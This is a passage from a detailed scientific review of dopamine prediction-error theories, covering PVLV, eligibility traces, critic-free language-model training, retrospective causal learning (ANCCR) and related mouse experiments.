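In *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the model with many more parts, including separate pathways for rewards and punishments and for different kinds of reward. The lateral habenula, a small structure that inhibits dopamine neurons, produces the pauses in their firing. Within each pathway, some units represent evidence that a reward is coming and others represent evidence against it.

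The opposing units let the model learn from missing rewards without erasing what it learned before. Extinction leaves the original connections largely intact, so the model relearns faster than it first learned, as animals often do. The burst at a cue now also varies with the probability of reward, which corrects a weakness of the 2007 equations.

The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, takes over the timing. A cue starts a changing pattern of activity there that represents the expected reward, and the reward's arrival clears it. This explains why dopamine neurons don't pause at the usual reward time when the reward comes early. Mollick and colleagues say that this memory links the cue to the reward in place of the chain.

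Most importantly for the dispute over chaining, the 2020 model allows the burst at a cue to train the amygdala. The earlier versions had forbidden this to prevent the cue from strengthening itself without limit. Mollick and colleagues instead rely on timing. Conditioning generally requires the cue to start at least 50 to 100 milliseconds before the reward, so a burst that a cue causes should come too soon to strengthen that same cue. It can still strengthen a cue that came earlier. (The margin may be thin, since a burst can last up to 200 milliseconds, and the model's steps of about 100 milliseconds are too coarse to test it.)

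Second-order conditioning now happens inside the model, in the basolateral amygdala, which is still consistent with Hatfield's lesion results. But PVLV has lost its sharpest difference from temporal-difference learning, because a trained cue can pass value to the cue before it, and the timing rule would not prevent that cue from training a third. PVLV now has, in effect, a short chain with one link for each cue instead of one for each moment, which would still avoid most of the problems of long delays.

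In the simulation of second-order conditioning, the added cue became excitatory if it ended when the trained cue began, and inhibitory if it lasted until the missing reward was due. The researchers changed the length of the cue by hand, so the model did not reproduce on its own the shift from excitation to inhibition that animals tend to show.

Mollick and colleagues made a similar adjustment to reproduce the effect of delay, weakening the timing signal as the delay grew. When the reward comes more than about four seconds after the cue, dopamine neurons respond to the cue but also keep responding to the reward, even after long training. This finding suggests that the two responses can change separately, but a temporal-difference learner with an imprecise clock would also produce a prediction error when a late reward arrived, because it couldn't predict exactly when the reward would come.

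### Evidence on the order of the two bursts

Mollick and colleagues predict that the burst at the cue should start to grow before the burst at the reward starts to shrink. This fits Pan's rats, which had both responses for much of their training, and the mice that Burke and colleagues trained with a minute between trials, whose response to the reward grew early in training. But in the untrained mice that Menegas and colleagues followed, the response to water shrank first. In PVLV, that order would require the primary value system to learn faster than the learned value system, which leaves cues with some value permanently after extinction.

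The gradual shift of the response from reward to cue, which Amo's team reported in mice in 2022, challenges PVLV more directly. O'Reilly and colleagues had counted the absence of such a shift in PVLV's favour, though they did not consider it strong evidence against temporal-difference learning. PVLV's two bursts can grow and shrink, but neither can move through an empty delay, so the model would need another mechanism to explain a response between cue and reward.

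## Ways to keep temporal-difference learning and mend the chain

PVLV doesn't use the chain, so it also lacks the sum of future rewards that explains why dopamine neurons respond less to a cue when the juice comes later. Other researchers keep the temporal-difference error but change other parts of the model, such as how far back each error reaches or what counts as a state. No single remedy solves all four of the chain's problems: its length, rare links, shared events and accumulating errors.

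### Eligibility traces

Besides speeding up a long chain, an eligibility trace helps where backward chaining settles on wrong values. In the earlier example, the one-step learner values the jingling leash and the rattling keys at 0.5, the value of the door that they share, although only the leash leads to a walk. A learner with traces in effect trains each cue on a mixture of the door's value, with weight 1 − λ, and the actual outcome, with weight λ:

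Leash: (1 − λ) × 0.5 + λ × 1 = 0.5 + 0.5λ

Keys: (1 − λ) × 0.5 + λ × 0 = 0.5 − 0.5λ

With λ = 0.9, the leash is worth 0.95 and the keys 0.05, which is nearly right, but the door is still worth 0.5. After the leash, the learner therefore has an error of −0.45 when the owner reaches the door and +0.5 when the walk begins, however long training lasts. If dopamine neurons signalled these errors, they would pause their firing at the door even though the walk was guaranteed.

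The repair also weakens as the cues share more states. If the owner spends 20 steps at the door, λ in the formulas becomes λ²⁰, which is only 0.12. The leash is then worth 0.56 and the keys 0.44.

How long a trace lasts in seconds depends on the length of a step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a trace with λ = 0.9 loses half its strength in 0.66 seconds, and a tone two seconds before juice gets 12 percent of the correction. Raising λ to 0.966 would increase the tone's share to half. But a longer trace also gives credit to a door that happened to slam during those two seconds, and only further trials can take that credit away. It also blurs timing, because a single drop of juice raises the value of every recent moment, whichever one mattered. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, concludes that traces would be too noisy to solve the problem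 over a gap as long as the one between eating and digestion.

### Longer returns and the training of language models

A learner can also skip links by adding up the rewards it receives over several steps before it relies on an estimate. Park and colleagues' simulated robots did much better with 25 steps than with one. At the extreme, the learner waits until the episode ends and uses no later estimate. This gives the leash and the keys their correct values and prevents errors from building up, but the estimates are noisier.

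Language-model training now tests this trade-off on a large scale. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When developers train one to solve mathematics problems, a program typically checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, possibly thousands of tokens after the step that made the answer right or wrong. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. PPO then uses a λ-weighted sum of temporal-difference errors to determine which tokens the model should produce more often.

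PPO can fail badly on long answers. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) blamed the critic in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* With the usual λ of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.6 percent in the correction for a token 100 places earlier, and practically none 1,000 places earlier. In principle, backward chaining could carry the reward to these earlier tokens over many updates. But almost every answer is a new sequence of tokens, so the same state seldom recurs, and the critic has to generalize from similar states.

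Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the critic with λ = 1, directly on the final reward. They also pretrained it on answers from a fixed model, because critics usually start as copies of a network that scores finished answers, which rates unfinished ones too low. Together, the two changes raised the model's score on a US mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes the more radical solution of dropping the critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times. Every token in an answer gets the same training signal, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, its tokens get +1.73 and the tokens of the other three get −0.58, even those in sensible steps. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that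 PPO with λ = 0.95 did much worse than GRPO but came close to it with λ = 1.

Many developers followed. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics" since then. Some developers kept using them, however. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, lists GRPO for Skywork-OR1 and DeepScaleR, for example, but PPO for Open-Reasoner-Zero and TinyZero.

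Wei and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The result depended on the batch size, which is the number of attempts the learner uses for each update.

| Task | Smaller batches | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points (4 and 16 attempts) | GRPO level or ahead (1,024 and 4,096 attempts) |
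| Tasks carried out by typing computer commands | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 and 512 attempts) | Within 0.6 points of each other (2,048 attempts) |

They explain this with an approximate formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect agreement:

agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the agreement that remains when there is no noise. A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the agreement above c, and a biased critic lowers c. For GRPO in a simulated running task, ν grew from 144 with 5 steps per episode to 4,032 with 200 steps. At ν = 4,032, an unbiased method (c = 1) reaches an agreement of 0.18 with a batch of 128 and 0.71 with a batch of 4,096. Noise therefore hurts whole-episode returns most when episodes are long and attempts are few.

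The critics' success in these experiments doesn't show that backward chaining works, because Wei and colleagues trained them with λ = 1, on full outcomes, and gave them information hidden from the model, such as the reference answer. PPO relied on later estimates only when it used the critic to evaluate individual steps. In the simulated control tasks, removing even that reliance changed scores by no more than 0.004 compared with the version that had relied on later estimates least. In this line of work, whole-episode returns now do most of what the chain was meant to do, with or without a critic.

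Animals may not be able to learn this way. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that training without a critic works unexpectedly well for language models, while evidence from standard reinforcement learning suggests that a group average generally can't replace one. A language model can also attempt the same problem 16 times from exactly the same starting point, whereas a monkey can't repeat the same morning in the forest, and its rewards don't arrive in separate episodes with a clear end.

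### Units in language models that track prediction errors

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal-difference errors inside trained models. At the end of each paragraph of an answer, they had the model finish the answer many times and took the share of correct endings as the value at that point. The temporal-difference error was the change in value from one paragraph to the next. They then trained a small network to predict this error from the model's internal activity, using only paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3.

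Fewer than one percent of the model's units were enough to make the prediction, and Xu and colleagues call these units "dopamine neurons". The activity of one of them peaked when the model found a critical step in a problem it had seemed unlikely to solve, and dipped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. Using the predicted errors to choose among four continuations at each paragraph raised average accuracy to 72.3 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for the best alternative.

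The values behind these errors came from complete answers, and no estimate was used to train another. The finding so far shows that a network can contain information about changes in its chance of success, but it isn't evidence that the network learned by backward chaining. Xu and colleagues did use temporal-difference learning to train a separate network, which they used to locate "value neurons". Switching off the top one percent of these neurons in one layer cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 to 37.0 percent, while switching off random neurons had little effect. They call these interventions preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that are unusually active in general.

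### Inferred states and learned memory

The most direct fix for the leash-and-keys problem is to include the earlier cue in the state. If "at the door after the leash" and "at the door after the keys" are different states, the one-step rule gives them values of 1 and 0, and no errors remain after training. The animal can't see this difference at the door, so it has to remember or infer it.

In many theories the learner keeps a belief state, a set of probabilities for the situations it might be in. If b(s) is the probability of situation s and w(s) is its learned value, the prediction is

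V = Σ b(s) w(s)

and the temporal-difference error works as before. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, cites three experimental studies as support for the idea that dopamine neurons use such states. In one of them, published in 2017, Clara Starkweather and colleagues gave mice an odour followed by water after a delay that varied from 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one version the water always came, and in the other it failed to come on 10 percent of trials.

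When water is certain, a mouse that has waited a long time should expect it at any moment. When water is not certain, the mouse should increasingly suspect that none is coming. Once half of the possible delays have passed, the probability that the trial has no water is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 18 percent. When only a twentieth of the delays remain, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.045), or 69 percent. Late water should therefore be less surprising than early water when water is certain, and more surprising when it is not. The dopamine responses matched this pattern. However, a learner that counted the steps until the water came could acquire similar expectations from experience, so the result doesn't prove that mice calculate probabilities.

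Inferred states also help with links that seldom recur, because the dog can ignore the television and the e-mail. But the error rule doesn't explain how the dog discovers which states are useful. Remembering everything would make the problem worse. Ten events that may or may not happen produce 1,024 possible histories, and if each history is a separate state, most states will hardly ever recur.

Gershman proposed a different repair, in which the learner also tracks its uncertainty about each weight and how the weights vary together. If a light has often come before a tone, their weights become linked, so later training with the tone and juice also raises the value of the absent light. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would have to experience the light and tone together again to raise the light's value. Gershman's method requires more computation, because a learner with 1,000 inputs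 has to maintain a table of a million numbers.

Gershman suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex prepares the inputs so that a simple error rule can link the two cues. Without that step, the model cannot link them but still learns ordinary conditioning. A 2012 experiment on rats with damage to this area had found the same pattern.

The learner can also learn to remember cues. A recurrent neural network receives its own previous activity as part of its input, so a cue can have a lasting effect. If remembering the leash reduces later prediction errors, training strengthens the connections that preserve the memory, so the designer doesn't have to keep the cue active the way PVLV's inventors did. In 2023, Jay Hennig and colleagues reported that networks trained only to predict value in tasks like Starkweather's developed activity that resembled belief states.

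This solves the shared-state problem but creates a new one. The usual training method for recurrent networks sends error information back through a stored record of everything the network did between the cue and the reward. This process is also a chain, and the information can fade along the way. It isn't clear, either, that the brain has such a record or could use it this way.

### Replay

Another remedy is to store experiences and learn from them again. In the tone-and-juice example with a learning rate of 0.2, the tone's value passed half its final level on the nineteenth trial. If the learner replays every trial four times, it makes five passes per trial and reaches that point after four real trials. Replay also helps when a link seldom recurs, because the learner can learn from one experience of it many times.

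Working through a stored sequence in reverse, as Sutton suggested, helps only a little by itself. In a chain of k links with a fixed learning rate, it saves k − 1 passes, so the tone would need 16 passes instead of 19. This is a much larger share of the passes when the learning rate is high. With a rate of 1, a single backward pass carries the full value of the juice to the tone, but each estimate then depends entirely on the most recent experience.

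The best-known evidence for replay comes from the hippocampus, where each "place cell" fires when an animal is in a particular place. In 2006, David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when rats paused for food at the end of a track, the cells for the places they had just passed fired again in reverse order, within a fraction of a second. Replay in this order would carry value back from the food. In 2016, Ellen Ambrose, Brad Pfeiffer and Foster found that reverse replay, but not forward replay, became more frequent when the reward at the end of the track increased.

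These recordings show that the brain can produce suitable sequences after a reward, but not that value passes along them. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues disrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity during which replay occurs in awake rats. The rats became worse at learning a maze task in which the correct turn depended on where they had just been. This would be expected if replay passes value back, but the disruption may equally have made the rats forget their last trip.

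Replay doesn't help with shared states, because a learner that replays a visit to the door has the same incomplete description each time. It doesn't remove accumulated errors either. Park and colleagues' one-step learners trained entirely on stored experience, and giving them far more of it didn't help with the 20-button puzzle.

### Early estimates of worth

Dayan proposes that the pleasure of eating is a provisional estimate of the food's eventual worth, which slower signals from the gut can correct. This estimate splits a long chain in two, because whatever led to the food can gain value as soon as the animal tastes it.

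The estimate φ enters the error as a difference between neighbouring states. Without discounting, the error becomes

δ(t) = r(t) + [φ(t+1) − φ(t)] + V(t+1) − V(t)

Researchers call this potential-based shaping. The added terms cancel because φ rises once and later falls by the same amount, so after training, V + φ equals the true value, whatever φ was. By contrast, adding a bonus for tasty food to the reward itself could permanently mislead the learner.

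In Dayan's simulation, a starting state led to a morsel of food on 30 percent of trials. The taste of the food began a sequence of ten states that ended with one unit of reward from digestion. The learning rate was 0.1. By the formula for the simple chain, the taste passes half its final value after 97 morsels, or about 320 trials, and the starting state learns little before then. If φ instead rises to 1 at the taste and falls back to 0 when the digestive reward is due, the taste causes an error of 1 the first time it appears. The starting state then passes half its final value of 0.3 after seven trials on average.

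A poor estimate can temporarily disrupt learning. Dayan also simulated an estimate that faded steadily after the taste, with the digestive reward spread over five steps. The value of the starting state rose quickly, fell between about trials 200 and 400, and then recovered. It fell because the fading estimate caused negative errors that reached the starting state before the positive errors from digestion did. Correcting a bad estimate therefore still depends on the slow backward chain.

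The greater limitation is that the estimate needs a source. Evolution could supply one for sweetness, but not for the jingle of a leash. Shaping also makes many juice experiments easier than they look, since the monkey tastes the juice at once and needs a chain only from the taste back to the tone.

### Several discount factors

A learner with one discount factor can't tell a small reward soon from a large one later if both have the same discounted value. A second discount factor lets it tell them apart. A reward of size R that is t steps away then has two values, γ₁ᵗR and γ₂ᵗR, and their ratio, (γ₁/γ₂)ᵗ, depends only on the delay.

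| Reward | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit after 2 steps | 0.81 | 0.36 | 2.25 |
| 1.37 units after 5 steps | 0.81 | 0.11 | 7.6 |

The ratio is correct even before learning is complete. In the simple chain, incomplete learning multiplies the value for every discount factor by the same probability, so that probability cancels out of the ratio. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, used this property to train artificial learners that could report the timing of a reward before they had finished learning how much it was worth.

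Masset and colleagues then looked for different discount factors in mice. Four odours signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The 50 dopamine neurons they analysed all tended to fire less to odours with longer delays, but some responded strongly only to the shortest delay, while the response of others declined gradually. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At a delay of 3.75 seconds, a neuron one standard deviation below the average would keep 2 percent of its response, and a neuron one standard deviation above it would keep 38 percent.

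The researchers could estimate the delay from the combined responses. For the three longer delays, the estimates were more accurate than those from a model with a single discount factor, but for the shortest delay they were not.

The same idea explains a result from a second task, in which mice moved along a virtual corridor towards water. Of 90 dopamine neurons, 53 clearly increased their firing over the last few seconds and 32 clearly decreased it. Suppose value grows by 25 percent at each step. The error is then γV(t+1) − V(t), or (1.25γ − 1)V(t). It is positive for a neuron with γ above 0.8 and negative for one with γ below 0.8, and in both cases it grows in size as value grows. For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors in one task had a correlation of 0.45 with those in the other, so the differences seem to come partly from the cells themselves.

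Other recordings link these differences to location. In rats, dopamine release discounts delayed food fastest in the outer part of the upper striatum and slowest in the lower striatum. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* shows two example neurons from monkeys, one deep in the midbrain with a discount factor of 0.66 and a shallower one with a discount factor of 0. A neuron with a discount factor of 0 would signal the Rescorla-Wagner error.

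A mixture of discount factors also resolves a problem with the original theory, which predicts the wrong curve for delayed juice. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that many small learners, each with its own constant discount factor, can together discount hyperbolically. If their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward after t steps is

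∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

which is exactly a hyperbola. A hyperbola that matches the choices of Schultz's monkeys at 4 seconds also comes close at 8 and 16 seconds. It gives 50 and 30 percent of the value at 2 seconds, where the monkeys' choices implied 50 and 25.

This remedy does the least to repair the chain. The leash and the keys still lead through the same door, so they have equal values at every discount factor. It helps mainly because values with a short horizon depend on few links, so the learner can rely on them while values with longer horizons are still developing. Long horizons also take in rewards from many later trials, which makes a good cue and a worthless one have similar values. Consistent with this, dopamine release in the lower striatum of rats took longer to differ between the two cues.

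### The free choice of states

Critics object that a theory that can change its states, its traces and its discount factors to suit each experiment can fit almost anything. They have a point. Suppose a modeller may assign any value to any moment. For any recorded series of dopamine responses δ(t), and with no discounting, setting

V(t+1) = V(t) + δ(t) − r(t)

makes every response a temporal-difference error. Real models have less freedom, because a learner must arrive at its values by training. After enough training, for example, the average error that follows any state must be zero. But a modeller can usually add a state, or suppose that training was incomplete.

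Defenders reply that every theory of learning has to describe what the animal perceives and remembers, and that experimenters can test this description separately. A belief state in Starkweather's task follows from the delays and probabilities that the experimenters chose, so the modeller can't adjust it to match the recordings. This reply is convincing when the states are fixed in advance, but weaker when someone finds suitable states after seeing the data, as with the assumption that juice switched off the remaining time labels. Lechen Qian and colleagues' analysis of cues that lose their predictive power has become a prominent case in this dispute.

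Another safeguard is to reuse the same parameter values in a new situation. Masset and colleagues used discount factors from the virtual corridor to estimate the delays that the odours signalled, and the estimates were better than chance for three of the four delays. Gershman kept the main parameter values from an earlier model of animal behaviour when simulating dopamine responses.

Experimenters can also test the error calculation without assumptions about states, by controlling the value signal directly. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes stimulating neurons in the nucleus accumbens that connect to dopamine neurons. If the accumbens neurons' activity represents value, a constant level V should produce an error of γV − V, which is slightly negative and becomes more negative as V grows. During long stimulation, the dopamine response settled below baseline,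 and lower still when the stimulation was faster. If the circuit only passed on value, the response would have stayed above baseline.

Cone and colleagues found that the total dopamine response rises temporarily during training, which is harder to reconcile with temporal-difference learning. Adding a new state to the model cannot produce this rise, so a defender of the theory has to argue that part of the response is not a prediction error.

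## Learning that looks back from the reward, 2022 to 2026

A learner could wait for a reward and then check which cues came before it, instead of predicting rewards at every moment. Kamin speculated about this kind of backward scan in 1967, and Jeong, Taylor and colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical model and tested it in mice in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). They argue that predicting forward is very demanding when there are many cues, whereas looking back from a rare reward requires only a memory of recent events. The learner doesn't need a chain of events linking the cue to the reward.

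### Converting a backward association into a prediction

The backward association is the share of rewards that came after the cue. To act on a cue, the animal needs the forward association, which is the share of cues that lead to a reward. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The last two terms amount to the number of rewards divided by the number of cues.

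| Situation | Cues | Rewards | Rewards that followed a cue | Backward | Rewards / cues | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after every cue | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward after one cue in ten | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward after every cue, plus 100 rewards without a cue | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Extinction, after training as in the first row | 100 | 0 | 0 | still 1 | 0 | 0 |

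There are no rewards in extinction, so the learner does not update the backward association. The forward prediction still falls to zero because the reward rate does. If rewards return, only the rate has to recover, which would explain why animals relearn an extinguished cue quickly.

### The model step by step

The model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". It replaces the counts in the table with fading memories:

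1. Each cue leaves an eligibility trace that starts at 1 and fades as e^(−t/T), where t is the time since the cue and T sets how long the memory lasts.
2. At each reward, the model moves its average M of the cue's trace at rewards towards the current trace E, so M ← M + α(E − M).
3. The model also keeps a running average B of the cue's trace at all times. The difference M − B is the backward contingency, meaning how much more strongly the cue is present in memory at rewards than at other times.
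4. Multiplying by the ratio of the reward's own running average to the cue's gives the forward contingency.
5. A weighted average of the two is the net contingency. Once this passes a threshold, the model treats the cue as a cause of the reward, and begins to look for causes of the cue as well.
6. The dopamine signal for an event is its net contingency with reward, adjusted for what other cues already explain.

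Suppose a tone comes two seconds before juice, once a minute, and T is 12 seconds. The trace at the juice is e^(−2/12), or 0.85. Its average over the whole minute is 12/60, or 0.2, so the backward contingency is 0.65. Now suppose a second drop of juice arrives each minute at a random time. The trace is 0.85 at half the drops and averages about 0.2 at the other half, so the backward contingency falls to 0.32 if T stays the same. The forward contingency stays at 0.65 because the reward rate has doubled.

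In simulations, the model reproduced blocking, overexpectation, conditioned inhibition and the usual shift of the dopamine response from reward to cue, so these effects don't distinguish between the two theories.

### Eleven tests

Jeong and colleagues designed experiments for which the theories make different, often opposite predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice that received drops of sugar water.

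| Procedure | Temporal-difference prediction | Retrospective prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average | Response to it shrinks slightly with experience | Response grows | Grew |
| The same, after a longer wait | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| A tone 3 seconds before sugar water | Response to the tone develops together with licking | Response develops first | Developed first |
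| Delay lengthened to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | Little change | No significant change |
| The same, at the old reward time | Pause | No pause | No pause |
| Extinction | Response to the tone fades along with licking | Response outlasts licking | Outlasted it |
| Extra sugar water between trials | No change, if the model ignores the time between trials | Response to the tone falls quickly | Fell faster than in extinction |
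| A second tone during the wait for sugar water | Negative response | Smaller positive response | Smaller positive response |
| Learning across the delay | Response moves back from reward to tone | No such movement | None found |
| Two tones in series | Response to the later tone grows first | Responses grow together | Grew together |
| Dopamine suppressed from the second tone to the reward | Mice don't learn about the first tone | Mice learn about it | All the mice learned |

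The result of the first test is hard to explain with temporal-difference learning. No prediction error should exceed the one caused by a completely unexpected reward, yet in all eight mice the dopamine response to sugar water increased with experience. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to learn that it was good. The increase is also consistent with Cone and colleagues' finding that the total dopamine response can grow during training.

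In the test with the longer delay, seven mice first learned that sugar water came 3 seconds after a tone began. The researchers then lengthened the tone from 2 to 8 seconds and kept the second of silence before the sugar water, which made the delay 9 seconds. The mice quickly learned to lick later, but their dopamine response to the tone barely changed. With the average discount factor that Masset and colleagues estimated in mice, 0.56 per second, the six extra seconds should have reduced the response by 97 percent.

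The retrospective model predicts little change because 9 seconds is short compared with the roughly half a minute between trials. But this prediction depends on a long memory. The trace at the reward falls only from 0.92 to 0.81 if T equals the time between rewards, but from 0.66 to 0.34 if T is a fifth of that time, as in some later simulations from the same laboratory. The result also conflicts with Masset's own recordings, in which dopamine neurons fired less to odours that signalled longer delays. The difference in training may matter, because Masset's mice learned a separate odour for each delay, whereas the mice in this experiment had already learned the tone with a short delay.

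The last three tests in the table bear most directly on backward chaining. Amo's team had found a gradual shift in the dopamine response from reward to cue, but this study did not, so the evidence is divided. The suppression test is more informative. In Maes and colleagues' second-order experiment, no reward followed the trained cue, so only the dopamine burst that they suppressed could have trained the new cue. Here sugar water still arrived, and the mice learned about the first tone even though dopamine between the second tone and the reward was well below its baseline. This suggests that the reward can train an early cue without any contribution from the events in between.

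Jeong and colleagues compared their results with standard versions of temporal-difference learning. They accept that a version with different states might fit the results, but argue that the theory cannot currently be refuted because its states can be chosen freely.

### Fewer rewards, faster learning

The retrospective model predicts, unusually, that each reward should change the backward association more when rewards are rare. Bayes' rule combines this association with the rates of cues and rewards, and all of these should describe the same stretch of the past. An association averaged over the last hour would be misleading if the learner combined it with rates from the last minute. The learner updates the rates all the time but the association only at rewards, so when rewards are rare, each update to the association must be larger for it to cover the same period as the rates.

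Let α₀ be the learning rate for the rates, which the learner updates every dt seconds, and let I be the time between rewards. The two averages forget the past equally fast if

α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(I/dt)

After n rewards, the old association keeps a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of its weight, which equals (1 − α₀)^(nI/dt). This fraction depends only on nI, the total training time, so ten rewards in an hour should produce as much learning as a hundred in an hour.

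Burke and colleagues tested this by playing mice a quarter-second tone, then giving them sugar water after one second of silence. Only the time between trials differed. They counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick reliably after the tone.

| Time between trials | Trials per day | Trials before licking | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 | 1.7 hours |
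| 60 seconds | 50 | 94 | 1.7 hours |
| 300 seconds | 11 | 16.7 | 1.4 hours |
| 600 seconds | 6 | 8.8 | 1.5 hours |
| 3,600 seconds | 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 hours |

Training time here is the number of trials multiplied by the average time between rewards. It did not differ significantly when rewards were 30 to 600 seconds apart on average. Removing nine out of ten trials did not change how long the mice took to learn. This rule broke down when trials were an hour apart, since it predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

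The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule. It appeared after 36 trials when they were 60 seconds apart and after 3.6 trials when they were 600 seconds apart, and in both groups it appeared before the licking did. With 3,600 seconds between trials, it appeared after two. The final size of the response also grew with spacing. As a percentage of the largest responses to sugar water, it was 31 percent at 60 seconds, 47 percent at 600 and 98 percent at 3,600.

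A similar pattern appeared with foot shocks. Mice shocked every 135 seconds began to freeze at the warning tone after a third as many shocks as mice shocked every 45 seconds.

### What else could explain the speed

Longer spacing also means fewer trials per day, more time in the apparatus and fewer sounds. Burke and colleagues tested these explanations separately:

- Mice with six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned no faster than the ordinary 60-second group. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after the last trial didn't help either.
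- Mice with 600 seconds between rewarded tones also heard a different, unrewarded tone about once a minute. They still learned in nine trials.
- Other mice in the 600-second condition received two drops of chocolate milk between trials. They learned in 12 trials, much closer to the 8.5 expected if only sugar water counts than to the 27 expected if every reward does.

To separate the effect of the time between rewards from that of the time between cues, the researchers kept the tones 60 seconds apart but gave sugar water after only half of them. The mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as when sugar water followed every tone. When it followed one tone in ten, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, compared with four in the 600-second group. Halving the chance of reward reduced how much the mice eventually licked, and two of the ten never learned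 to lick, although they developed dopamine responses to the tone.

These experiments also measured dopamine when the sugar water failed to come. If value passes back along a chain, dopamine should start to drop at a missing reward no later than it starts to respond to the tone. In mice rewarded half the time, the response to the tone appeared after 25 unrewarded trials, and the drop appeared only after 107. A drop is harder to detect than a rise, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole delay, because the response to the tone had nearly levelled off before the drop was half developed.

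### How rival models fit

Burke and colleagues searched for settings that would let other models reproduce the number of trials each group needed. They scored the models with the Akaike information criterion, for which lower is better, but did not penalize extra parameters.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning with overlapping time signals (microstimuli) | 445.5 |
| SOP, a later model by Wagner in which cues and rewards need time to recover between trials | 373.5 |
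| Temporal-difference learning with a learning rate that grows with the time between rewards | 352.7 |
| Retrospective model | 347.2 |

The ordinary temporal-difference model did badly, but most of the gap closed when the researchers gave it the retrospective model's rule for the learning rate. They kept the other settings from the earlier fit, so a full search might have closed more of it. They object that temporal-difference learning offers no reason for such a rule, because it updates at every step. This is a reasonable objection to the explanation, but the data still don't rule out prediction errors as the teaching signal.

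The results provide even less evidence about backward chaining. The delay from the tone to the sugar water was 1.25 seconds in every group that learned about sugar water. The temporal-difference model failed because its learning rate was fixed. It could link the tone to the sugar water with little chaining, because it had long eligibility traces, which kept about 90 percent of their strength over the delay in the best-fitting version.

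Another approach uses information theory. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that animals learn according to how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come. This approach also predicts that animals learn more per trial when trials are further apart. But Burke and colleagues point out that existing versions predict animals will need as many rewards to learn when the cue is rewarded half the time as when it is always rewarded, which isn't what they found. A version in which rewards trigger the calculation might do better.

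*Publisher Correction* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, August 2026) corrected misaligned plots of licking in one example mouse from the 3,600-second group and doesn't change any of the results.

### Ramps that depend on spacing

*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) showed that the steady rise in dopamine before some rewards, called a ramp, depends on the time between trials. Mice heard an eight-second tone, and sugar water came one second after it ended. Dopamine ramped only when the time between trials averaged 8 seconds instead of 55 and the tone's pitch changed steadily, so the mice could tell how close the reward was. The ramps appeared on the first day with the shorter gap and vanished when either condition changed. A second group of nine mice, trained in a different order, gave the same result.

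In the retrospective model, the memory constant T grows with the time between rewards. Floeder and colleagues set T to a fifth of that time, which makes the average trace of each part of the tone 0.2. In the numbers below, the start of the tone and its last change count as separate cues.

| | Short spacing (17 seconds between rewards) | Long spacing (64 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory constant T | 3.4 s | 12.8 s |
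| Backward contingency of the start of the tone, 9 s before reward | 0.07 − 0.2 = −0.13 | 0.50 − 0.2 = 0.30 |
| Backward contingency of the last change, 2 s before reward | 0.56 − 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.86 − 0.2 = 0.66 |

With long spacing, the start of the tone already counts as a cause of the reward and explains much of what follows, so the dopamine response comes mainly at the start. With short spacing, the memory of the start has nearly gone when the reward arrives, and only the later parts of the tone count as causes. The model was wrong in one detail: it predicted a negative response to the start of the tone with short spacing, but the mice had a small positive one, perhaps because of their earlier training.

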